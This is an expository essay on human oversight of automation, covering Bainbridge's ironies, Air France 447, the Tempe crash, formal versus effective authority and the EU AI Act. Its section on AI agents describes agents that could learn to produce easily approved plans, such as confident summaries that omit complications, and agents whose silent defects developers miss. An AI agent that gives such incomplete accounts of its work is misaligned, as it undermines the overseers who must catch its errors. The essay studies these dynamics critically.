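Even an operator who has kept all her skills may not have time to use them. Suppose the pressure controller sticks, and a vessel downstream will overflow in eight minutes. An alarm sounds after three minutes. The operator takes two minutes to work out what is wrong, half a minute to choose a valve and a few seconds to close it, and the level stops rising two minutes after that. She has prevented the overflow with less than half a minute to spare. If the alarm had sounded a minute later, the vessel would have overflowed even if she had responded just as quickly.

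A takeover has five steps: noticing the problem, understanding it, deciding what to do, doing it and checking the effect. Any of them can go wrong. The operator may miss the alarm, or hear it and blame the wrong valve. She may know what is wrong but follow a procedure meant for a different fault, or choose the right valve and close it too far. If the liquid level responds slowly, she may think a correct action has failed and undo it.

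All five steps share the same eight minutes, so a delay in one leaves less time for the rest. People don't always take the steps in order. An operator who acts before she understands the problem can shorten the time she has left.

### Minutes and seconds

Bainbridge thought the right preparation for a takeover depends on how fast the failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically, so nobody has to take over. But an aircraft can't be shut down in the air, and some processes are too complex or costly to stop, so a person or an automatic system has to keep them stable.

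In Bainbridge's scheme, automatic protection handles failures that develop in seconds, and the operator handles those that allow several minutes. For failures in between, she suggested that operators might "buy time" with overlearned responses, practised so often that they no longer require thought. A refinery operator might learn to cut the heat to the column whenever the pressure jumps, whatever the cause. This might give her ten minutes to find out that the controller had stuck.

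An operator using an overlearned response acts before understanding the failure, which is safe only if the same action suits every failure that looks the same. Bainbridge therefore said that operators need frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and that engineers must understand the plant's failures well enough to cover every category. If a response takes more actions than a person has time for, a machine has to do some of them.

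Bainbridge didn't think written procedures were enough, because nobody can write one for every event. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to "provide intelligence".

### A fallback that sees only hard cases

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1 moment in 1,000 in the running of a plant is hard. An operator handles 99% of the easy moments correctly and 60% of the hard ones. When she runs the plant by hand, her overall success rate is

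0.999 × 99% + 0.001 × 60% = 98.96%

Then the company installs a machine that handles every easy moment and leaves her only the hard ones. Her success rate is now 60%, although she has lost no skill.

This is a *selection effect*, because the figure fell only when the machine began selecting which moments reached her. The plant is much safer with the machine, though a manager who compared the two figures might conclude that automation had ruined a good operator. In a million moments, she would mishandle 10,390 under manual control, 9,990 of them easy ones, compared with 400 with the machine.

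To find out whether she has lost skill, the company has to compare her past and present success rates in hard moments. If that rate has fallen from 60% to 50%, her lost skill causes another 100 failures in every million moments. With her skill unchanged, her overall success rate would rise from 60% to 79.5% if the machine handed over one easy moment for every hard one, perhaps because of false alarms.

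A designer can make the same mistake before the company buys the machine, by assuming that people who succeeded 98.96% of the time when they ran the plant will succeed just as often when they take over from a machine. Bainbridge wrote that automation can make the difficult parts of a job more difficult by taking away the easy parts. That may also be true, but takeovers would go worse than ordinary manual control even if the difficult parts stayed as difficult as before.

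### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measured its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The Airbus A330 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing everyone on board. Searchers took 23 months to recover the flight recorders, which French investigators used to reconstruct the flight in the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

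The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one in the right seat was flying. He had 2,936 flying hours and the other had 6,547.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The pilot in the right seat takes the controls |
| 11 seconds | His colleague says that they have lost the speeds |
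| 31 seconds | The left display shows the correct airspeed again. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The recordings end |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle (the *angle of attack*) and lose lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled to the right, and the pilot flying corrected it with sidestick movements that went more or less from one stop to the other. He also pulled back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough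 to stop climbing.

The BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs. The aircraft would have kept rolling gradually, but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The crew therefore had little to do at first except keep the wings level. The pilot himself used up most of the available time by putting the aircraft into a climb it couldn't sustain.

The pilots noticed that something was wrong. The autopilot's disconnection set off a loud warning, and both pilots soon remarked on the airspeed. But the BEA concluded that they probably never understood that they had a "simple" loss of airspeed readings, and that they never realised they had stalled. Neither pilot asked for Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed, which called for switching off the automatic systems and setting a known pitch and thrust.

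The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. They may not have registered it or believed it. Crews on other flights that had lost their airspeed readings also found the stall warning surprising, and many thought it inconsistent with the situation. The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he said he had the impression of speed and reduced the thrust to idle. The copilots' training material linked a certain kind of vibration to both excessive speed and an approaching stall, but on the A330 it occurs only near a stall.

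Then the instruments made it harder to check the effect of his actions. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, and without those readings the stall warning stopped. When he lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. To a pilot who doesn't know why, lowering the nose seems to cause the stall.

### How well the crash fits Bainbridge's argument

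The evidence for Bainbridge's argument about skill is fairly strong, although it doesn't show skill decay. Airline pilots had practically no experience of flying by hand at high altitude, because the autopilot did it, and neither copilot had trained in it. The overcorrected rolls look like the corrections of Bainbridge's inexperienced operator, who sets the process swinging around its target. But there is no sign that these pilots had once been good at flying by hand at high altitude and lost the ability, so they more likely never learned it.

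The aircraft also handled differently from usual. When the computers rejected the airspeed readings, they switched the flight controls to a backup mode in which the sidestick acted more directly on roll and there was no automatic protection against stalling. Even a pilot well practiced in the normal mode would have needed a moment to adapt.

Lack of recent practice doesn't explain why they missed the procedure. Both copilots had done an exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous six months, and the pilot flying had done his just four months before the crash. In the simulator, however, the airspeed readings failed just after take-off, without any fault messages and with the controls in their normal mode. At cruise altitude, the crew faced a long series of messages. Air France had partly met Bainbridge's first condition for an overlearned response, but not her second.

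The pilots' current knowledge is harder to judge. They weren't drowsy. They had been discussing the weather and had changed course two minutes earlier. They may not have known how close the aircraft was to its limits at that altitude, but a pilot flying by hand might not have known that either.

Much of the evidence points to the displays. A check in the flight-control computers detected the blocked airspeed probes, as designed, but the crew saw only its consequences, such as the change of control mode, and no message that the airspeed readings were unreliable. Norman's complaint about automation that operates without explanation applies more clearly here than to Flight 006. Bainbridge had recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, and this autopilot did, but the pilots had to work out why.

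Other signals misled or distracted the pilots. The flight director's display disappeared and reappeared several times, and when the continuous stall warning began, the display showed a command to raise the nose slightly. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before that warning. Neither pilot could easily see how the other was moving his sidestick.

Crew coordination also failed, for reasons that had little to do with automation. The captain left no instructions for crossing the stormy region ahead, and he never told the two copilots together which of them was in charge. He had implicitly chosen the less experienced one, but the other gradually took the lead. At one point the pilot in the left seat took control, and the pilot in the right seat took it back almost immediately without saying so.

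The BEA also studied 13 other flights on which an Airbus A330 or A340 lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, and every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Apart from some deliberate descents, their altitudes varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. The BEA found no sign that any of these crews had followed the procedure, so skipping it can't alone explain why Flight 447 crashed.

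These flights can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the BEA chose flights with enough data and left out several other known events. But in May 2009, the record of pilots handling this failure would have looked reassuring.

The BEA concluded more generally that the industry had assumed too much about human performance. The industry's safety model assumed that a crew could always control the aircraft first and then diagnose the fault. On Flight 447 the crew lost control of the flight path, which made the fault harder to diagnose, and not understanding the situation then made it harder for them to regain control. Multiplying the chances of success at each step of a takeover, as if the steps were independent, would underestimate how often they fail together.

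### Startle

The BEA thought a "startle effect" helped explain the pilot's first, excessive inputs. Psychologists usually reserve *startle* for the brief reflex that follows a sudden, intense stimulus such as a loud noise. *Surprise* occurs when events don't match what a person expected, and it can last until the person works out what is going on.

The BEA used the term for both, but they explain different parts of the flight. A reflex could explain a sharp pull on the sidestick in the first seconds, but not why the pilot was still pulling a minute later. The BEA acknowledged that the persistence was harder to explain and suggested several possible reasons, including his concentration on the roll and his earlier wish to climb out of the clouds.

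Nobody measured either pilot's startle, so the BEA inferred it from what the pilots said and did. It cited a similar case from 2003, involving another A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM. Both TAM pilots pulled up when their autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the sidestick would go. But they reacted to the stall warnings by pushing the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. Startle may therefore cause a takeover to begin badly without determining the outcome.

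The evidence on surprise is better. In 2013 Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a simulator with a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded promptly and in much the same way when these events came in the form they knew from training, but their responses varied widely and were often less appropriate when the events came unexpectedly.

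The NASA slides *Human Factors of Automation In The Airline Cockpit* interpret this as a skill that pilots never really acquire. Airlines train pilots for each kind of abnormal event with a single example, so pilots may learn the example rather than how to recognise the event. The Air France exercise after take-off fits this description closely.

### Taking back control of a car

The same slides list reasons flying is safe despite these problems, including two pilots, a lot of training, wide tolerances and time to think. Drivers have much less of each. Carmakers can't select their customers and can hardly train them. The crew of Flight 447 had more time before the stall warning than a driver usually gets before a collision.

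A *partly automated* car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. In a *conditionally automated* car, the driver may do something else until the car signals her to take over. Most experiments on takeover time concern this signal.

In a 2017 study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control of an automated car when there is no emergency. Twenty-six people drove a simulated automated car on a motorway, sometimes while reading a magazine, and the car prompted them from time to time to take over. The median time was about four and a half seconds without the magazine and six with it, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. In the earlier experiments that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, many of them with an obstacle ahead, drivers took about three seconds on average.

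In 2019, Bo Zhang and her colleagues combined 129 studies of takeover time. Drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only on a screen. They were slower when they were holding a phone or other device or looking away from the road. Individual times also tended to vary more when the average was longer.

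These averages are easy to misuse. Suppose 90 drivers out of 100 take over in 3 seconds and the other 10 take 12 seconds. The mean is 3.9 seconds. If the car gives 7 seconds' warning, one driver in ten will be too late, but an engineer who looks only at the mean might think that drivers have about 3 seconds to spare. She needs to know how many drivers miss the deadline, and a small experiment gives a poor estimate of that.

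The average also depends on the deadline, because drivers hurry when the situation is urgent. An experiment with five seconds' warning will produce short times, but that doesn't show that the drivers were ready. Conversely, a driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study who took 20 seconds with an empty road ahead might have taken over in 5 if she had to.

Repeated trials can also make takeovers look faster than they would be on a real road. A participant will probably respond faster on her third takeover of the afternoon than on her first, but a driver on a real road may be taking over for the first time in months.

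Takeover time usually ends when the driver first steers, brakes or switches off the automation. Of the five steps, this measures when she begins to act, but not whether she has understood why she had to take over. She can grab the wheel within two seconds and still steer into the next lane without checking it. The pilot on Flight 447 took the controls almost instantly, so his takeover would score very well on this measure.

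### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one operator behind the wheel. Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car hit and killed her at about 39 miles an hour.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the automated system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to avoid braking for false alarms, so it sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the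 impact.

The operator's job was to watch the road, and for that she had several seconds. If her job had been to respond to alerts, she would have had 0.2 seconds, which is too short for anyone to take over a car. A car braking hard from 40 miles an hour on a dry road stops in about 23 metres, a distance it covers in 1.3 seconds at that speed. An operator who saw Herzberg four seconds before the impact could have taken more than two seconds to react and still stopped in time.

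The operator was looking down at her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and said the contributing factors included Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

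The takeover failed at the first step, so the crash can't show whether the operator's driving skills had declined. It gives limited support to Bainbridge's point about monitoring, since people also look at their phones in cars they drive themselves. To show that automation makes this worse, researchers have to compare phone use with and without it.

### Where drivers look

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared driving with and without partial automation. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators. When partial automation was on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do things unrelated to driving, such as texting. Vasta and Biondi left out studies that gave drivers another task only when the automation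 was on, whose design would have produced the difference artificially.

Vasta and Biondi found no significant difference in drivers' mental workload between partial automation and manual driving. One possible reason is that supervising the car takes effort, and an experiment they cite found that it could increase workload over a long drive. Another is that they combined questionnaires, heart rates, brain activity and reaction times, which often disagree with one another.

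An earlier review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), found a large drop in drivers' workload. Drivers rated it at 43.5 out of 100 for manual driving, 38.6 with cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front, and 22.7 when the car also steered. The ratings came from questionnaires, and many of the cars in the studies didn't require the driver to watch the road. Both reviews can be right if drivers find automation restful mainly when they are allowed to stop supervising it.

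De Winter and colleagues also suggest that automating the steering affects attention so much because a driver who steers has to look at the road and correct her course at least every three seconds or so. She still has to do this with cruise control alone, which limits how long she can look at anything else. Once the car steers, nothing forces her to look back at the road. In 12 studies that gave drivers a task on a screen in the car, drivers completed 12% more of it with cruise control than when driving manually, but 161% more when the car also steered.

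Drivers can give the attention that automation frees to their surroundings instead of a screen. De Winter and colleagues found that drivers of automated cars could have better situation awareness than manual drivers if they were instructed or otherwise motivated to look for objects around them. Their situation awareness got worse when they did something unrelated to driving.

Vasta and Biondi reviewed how people behave while the automation works, not how well they take over, and excluded studies that tested only takeovers. Their review doesn't show how many more crashes the extra glances cause, or whether the automation prevents more crashes than they cause. A driver who looks at her phone for three seconds is safer during that time if the car is keeping its lane than if she is steering. She is worse off only if she has to take over during those three seconds.

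## Formal authority and effective authority

The refinery operator's job description gives her the right to switch off the automatic controllers and the duty to do so if they fail. *Formal authority* is this kind of right and duty to decide or override, set by a rule or job description. *Effective authority* is the practical ability to change the outcome in the time available. The operator had both when the company installed the controllers. Ten years later, she still has formal authority but may no longer have effective authority.

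In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole described a similar split inside companies. A manager may have the right to approve a project, but if her subordinate knows far more about it, she will usually approve what he recommends, so in practice he decides. The subordinate may have his own goals, whereas a pressure controller has none. When effective authority moves to a machine, its output determines what happens, and the people who designed and configured it have made the final decision.

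### Four conditions

A person has effective authority over a machine's failures if she meets four conditions:

- Information: she can tell that the machine is heading for an outcome she would want to prevent.
- Time: she can still prevent it once she knows.
- Competence: she knows what to do and can do it.
- Willingness: she would actually do it, given what it might cost her.

She also needs controls that work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option", because pressing it makes no difference. Their conditions for effective oversight are the power to affect the system, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They leave out competence because it mainly helps a person meet these conditions, and they treat time pressure as something that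 can undermine them. For a human fallback, it helps to list time and competence separately, because she has less time when the plant runs faster and loses competence through lack of practice.

An operator who lacks even one of these conditions loses effective authority. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had the time, the competence and good reason to turn the ship, but they didn't know it was off course.

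Effective authority also comes in degrees. An operator might be able to handle a stuck valve but not a false temperature reading. One could measure her effective authority as the share of the machine's serious errors that she would correct in time. This share depends on what she would do, so a count of her past interventions can't measure it.

None of the conditions for effective authority requires a person to choose well, so someone who overrides a machine and makes things worse still has that authority.

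### How authority moves without a decision

Suppose that when the controllers are first installed, the operator needs four minutes to deal with a stuck controller and a vessel takes eight minutes to overflow, which leaves her four minutes to spare. Over ten years, lack of practice slows her to six minutes. Meanwhile, the company runs more product through the column, which the controllers' precision allows, and the vessel now overflows in five minutes, a minute before she can deal with the fault.

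The company installed the controllers and later raised production, but nobody decided that the operator should lose the ability to overrule them. Either change alone would have left her enough time to do so, and a manager who checked only the new production rate against her old response time would have found the increase safe.

Formal authority stayed the same because it changes only when someone rewrites a rule. Effective authority depends on practice, staffing and the speed of the process, which can all change without anyone mentioning the operator. If a few weeks in a simulator brought her response time back down to four minutes, she would regain effective authority without any change to her job description.

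### Hard cases

A supervisor may have a working stop button for a machine she doesn't understand. If she can see the harm coming, as when a robot's arm swings towards a worker, the button gives her effective authority. But if the machine is a program that assesses welfare claims, and a wrong assessment looks just like a right one, she can only press the button at random. The program's designers then hold effective authority over its errors. She has a little more effective authority if stopping the program causes little disruption, because she can stop it whenever she feels uneasy, without knowing what is wrong.

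Another operator can recognise a bad decision and override it, but her employer reprimands her if she overrides the machine and is wrong, and does nothing if she follows the machine and it is wrong. This gives her a reason to follow the machine even when she is fairly sure it has made a mistake. Sterz and colleagues suggest that merely having to file a report after each override could discourage people who think they couldn't explain their reasons well.

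In everyday cases, the managers who set the penalty for overriding the machine hold effective authority. They don't hold it in every case, since the operator would probably still override the machine to save a colleague's life. Overriding is an unattractive option but a real one, so she also keeps some of the responsibility.

A third operator has never intervened, because the machine has always been right. Her record can't show whether she has effective authority, because it would be the same whether she checked that each decision made sense and was ready to step in if it didn't, or approved everything unread. Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that watching without intervening is not idle, even though it changes no actual outcome, because the watcher would have stopped a bad decision. So the operator holds effective authority if she checks the decisions, and the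 machine holds it if she approves them unread. After enough years without a failure, a careful operator may stop checking.

Bainbridge mentioned an automated plant with the opposite split, where operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were there. The managers had the formal authority to decide that the plant should run automatically. When they were absent, the operators had effective authority because they understood the process, had all night, could run the plant by hand and wanted to. When a manager was in the control room, the operators still had the knowledge, time and ability to run it by hand, but were no longer willing to.

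The operators could defy the managers only because they could still run the plant by hand. Operators who had never learned to do so might have left it on automatic every night, and the managers would have taken this for obedience.

### Policies that require a human

Governments often try to make algorithms safe by giving a person formal authority over them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, proposals, guidance papers and other documents that do this. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, so an agency could comply by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement. They suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information,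 but none defines "meaningful" precisely.

Green concludes that the vast majority of research finds that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Some people follow bad advice, and others reject good advice. London police who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

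The police and the judges both failed as overseers. When officers trusted a false match, the software largely determined whom they suspected. The judges, however, decided for themselves who went to jail, so they had effective authority and, in Green's view, mostly used it badly. A weakened human fallback might explain why the officers failed, but it doesn't explain why the judges did.

Sterz and colleagues take a more hopeful view of the research. They cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and studies of what helps people catch them. Green himself mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. He says that how much human oversight could improve is an open empirical question, though he doubts that training and design could fully fix it. Even a reviewer who slightly lowers the average quality of decisions could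 be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster, but there would have to be evidence that she does.

Unreliable oversight can also be better than none. Suppose an algorithm gets 10% of cases wrong, and reviewers correct three in ten of its errors without adding any of their own. The error rate falls to 7%. But if officials without the algorithm got only 5% wrong, and the agency adopted it because a person would review its decisions, then the promise of oversight raised the error rate from 5% to 7%. Green's second main objection is that human oversight makes people feel safe about algorithms they should reject. He wants agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to show by experiment that staff can oversee it and then to get public approval.

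Some of the guidance Green reviewed treats a decision as automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. By this measure, even a careful reviewer's decisions would count as automated if the algorithm were excellent. Green objects on different grounds, arguing that if people often need to overrule an algorithm, the agency should improve or drop it.

### The nearest person takes the blame

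Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The city's police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, not facial recognition, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet Green reports that the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but they hadn't chosen the system.

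The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator nearest to an accident absorbs the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Her main cases included Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

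Formal authority makes it easy to blame the operator, because the rules name her as the person in charge. Whether the blame is unfair depends on which condition for responsibility she lacked and why. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had the power to affect it, enough knowledge, and control over their own actions. This would excuse an operator whose displays hid the danger. One might add that people can be to blame for losing one of these conditions, as a drunk driver is for losing control. An operator whose skill faded because her employer never let her practise is not to blame for that loss.

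After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had removed other safeguards, so the case partly fits Elish's argument. But the operator lacked the information only because she was looking at her phone. She had given up effective authority that she could have kept, so it was reasonable to blame her, though not her alone.

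Overseers seem to sense when their authority is only formal. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment about a drone crash in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. This finding concerns how overseers see their own part, and other people may still blame them.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Article 14 mainly addresses the *provider*, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

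- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk.

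These duties go well beyond formal authority. Baum and Laux contrast them with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. They call a person whose approval the system needs a "gate", and a person who can interrupt a system that otherwise runs on its own a "switch". The wording of Article 22 seems to call for a gate, and someone who approves everything would still be one. Baum and Laux read Article 14 as requiring a switch who is prepared and able to intervene. A gate does have one advantage, which is that the system cannot act if the person falls asleep.

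The two articles cover some of the four conditions better than others. They cover information at length but time only implicitly, since nobody could oversee a system effectively without enough of it. On willingness, the deployer must give overseers authority, but neither article forbids managers from penalising them for using it. Making overseers aware of automation bias may not help much, since Skitka's students still followed wrong instructions after learning about such errors.

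The largest gap is in ensuring that overseers stay competent. Article 26 requires competent overseers but sets no test, no interval for retesting and no minimum amount of practice without the system. One can read it as a continuing duty, because an overseer who has lost the necessary competence no longer meets the requirement. A company could then break the law by letting its staff get out of practice, but without a test neither the company nor a regulator would know. By comparison, US rules generally require an airline pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, a modest amount of practice that an inspector can check.

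The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

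In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an AI agent damages the abilities that oversight requires. If they are right, an employer can't fix a weakened human fallback by assigning someone to watch the agent all day.

They start from the fact that the person using an agent usually also has to oversee it. She gives it a task, approves its steps and checks the result, but the agent produces plans, messages and edits faster than she can read them, so she starts approving out of habit. Because she no longer does the task herself, her skill and her understanding of it decline, and she becomes less able to tell which steps deserve attention.

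Mitchell and colleagues add that an AI company might train its next agent on users' approvals. If users approve plans carelessly, the training would then reward agents for plans that are easy to approve, such as confident summaries that leave out complications, and such plans would make users even more careless.

There is some direct evidence that people oversee agents badly. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shipi Dhanorkar, Passi and Mihaela Vorvoreanu, in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This fits the experiment in which programmers missed most of an agent's silent defects. Other evidence is much weaker. It includes blog posts and an anonymous Reddit comment, which show that some users find the work dull but not how many do.

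The claim that overseeing agents makes people worse at it needs different evidence. A direct test would measure how many of an agent's errors people catch, then measure again after some of them had overseen agents for several months and others had done the same work by hand. Mitchell and colleagues describe no such study. They rely partly on older automation research and on the Polish colonoscopy study, whose doctors used a program that marks images but takes no actions.

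They also cite an experiment that recorded the brain activity of people writing essays with and without a language model, and a survey that linked AI use to weaker critical thinking. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call the essay study "suggestive at most". The essay study had 54 participants, had not passed peer review, and drew a published critique of its analysis. The survey can't show whether AI use weakens critical thinking, since people who dislike thinking critically may use AI more.

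Most of this evidence also comes from people who used AI to do their work, which isn't the same as overseeing the AI. A student who lets a program write her essay may not be checking it at all. A developer with a coding agent does some of both, so the evidence is more relevant to her than to someone hired only to watch for failures.

Margondai and colleagues contrast this evidence with research on earlier technologies. Across 57 studies of more than 400,000 older adults, those who used more technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Reviews of classroom studies found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. These results make a general decline in thinking less likely, but they don't show whether a developer who has approved an agent's work for a year can still find its mistakes.

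The feedback through training is more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop and cite evidence for one part of it, that users tend to prefer and trust models that agree with them. They don't show that it has made any company's agents harder to oversee.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that people are expected to authorise while it works. That difference doesn't rule out adaptation. They also reply that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up, which would be a problem even if overseeing agents did no harm to anyone's skills. A developer who can check ten edits an hour from an agent may be just as skilled when it makes a thousand, but she won't have time to check them all.

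## Why a weakened fallback goes unnoticed

Over ten years, the time the refinery operator took to deal with a stuck controller rose from four minutes to six. A timed simulator test could have shown this, but nobody gave her one. The column ran more smoothly every year, so her managers had no reason to think anything was getting worse.

Bainbridge's premises explain why a human fallback might weaken. Four more premises would explain why a company doesn't find out until something fails:

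1. The company sees how well people do without the automation only when the automation is absent.
2. It sees every day how well people do with the automation, and that improves.
3. The first people to take over from the automation still have the skills they learned before it arrived.
4. Nobody has to measure what the company doesn't see.

If all four hold, people's unaided performance can fall for years while every figure a manager sees improves. But each has exceptions.

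People work without automation more often than the argument suggests. Airline pilots normally take off by hand, the Polish clinics did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, and refineries take controllers out of service for maintenance. A company could learn from these occasions, but most of them are easy, often because someone chose a quiet moment. Holding the column steady for an hour on a calm afternoon shows little about how an operator would cope with a stuck controller at three in the morning.

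Assisted performance usually improves, which is why companies buy automation, but the experienced doctors in Norway found no more growths with AI than without it. Assisted performance should also fall when the person's skill declines, but the drop may be small because she may contribute little to the total. Suppose a machine catches 98 of every 100 faults and the operator used to catch one of the other two. If she loses her skill entirely, the total falls from 99 to 98. If the company also upgrades the machine so that it catches 99, the total stays at 99.

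Veterans can also hide a decline in a team's skill. Suppose a plant has ten operators who each handle 95% of takeovers correctly. One retires every year, and each replacement, who has never run the plant by hand, handles 60% correctly. The team's average falls by 3.5 percentage points a year and reaches 74% after six years. With one takeover a year, the company should expect about one mishandled takeover over those six years, compared with 0.3 if nobody had retired.

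This lasts only until the veterans leave, and they may notice before then that the newcomers are struggling. Wiener and Curry heard about rusty copilots from the people who trained them. But veterans can notice only if they see a newcomer try to do the work by hand.

Some people do have to show that they can cope. Gan and Gan describe the rules for licensed operators of US nuclear reactors, who must pass an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. To keep an active licence, they must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. The shifts might mostly give them practice at monitoring, but the test and exercises are meant to identify weak operators before an accident. Accountants and programmers usually have no comparable requirements.

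### Counting real takeovers

A company that measures nothing else can still count how often its operators succeed when they really have to take over from the automation. Suppose they used to handle 95% of takeovers correctly and now handle 75%, so their error rate has risen fivefold, from 5% to 25%. One or two mishandled takeovers could be bad luck, so the company needs a rule for when to raise an alarm, such as when operators mishandle at least three takeovers out of 16.

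If the takeovers are independent and people mishandle each one with probability *q*, the chance that they mishandle exactly *k* of the 16 is

C(16, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(16 − *k*)

where C(16, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* takeovers out of 16. That gives:

| Mishandled takeovers out of 16 | If operators still succeed 95% of the time | If they now succeed 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
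| 0 | 44.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 37.1% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| 3 or more | 4.3% | 80.3% |

The company would raise a false alarm 4.3% of the time and catch a real decline 80% of the time. This meets a common standard for experiments, which is at most 5% false alarms and at least an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Fewer than 16 takeovers would not meet it. At one takeover a year, the company needs 16 years of records, all from after the decline, and many of the operators will have left by then. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, which still doubles the number of failures, would take more than 150 takeovers.

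A sensible manager might accept weaker evidence, because a false alarm may mean only a few days of simulator time, whereas a missed decline could mean losing the plant. If she acts on two failures out of 16 instead of three, she catches 94% of real declines but gets a false alarm 19% of the time. Even if she acts on the first mishandled takeover, though, she will wait four years for it on average, and there is a 24% chance that the first five years pass without one.

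Investigators can also learn much more from one failed takeover than a tally would show. From the crash of Flight 447 alone, the BEA established that neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, but this finding came too late to prevent the crash.

A company with 16 similar refineries can pool 16 takeovers in a year, if the refineries record them in the same way and their operators are about equally out of practice. A company with one refinery could stage 16 failures on a simulator in a few days. Its operators would probably do better there than on a real night shift because they would be expecting trouble, so a good score would be less informative than a bad one.

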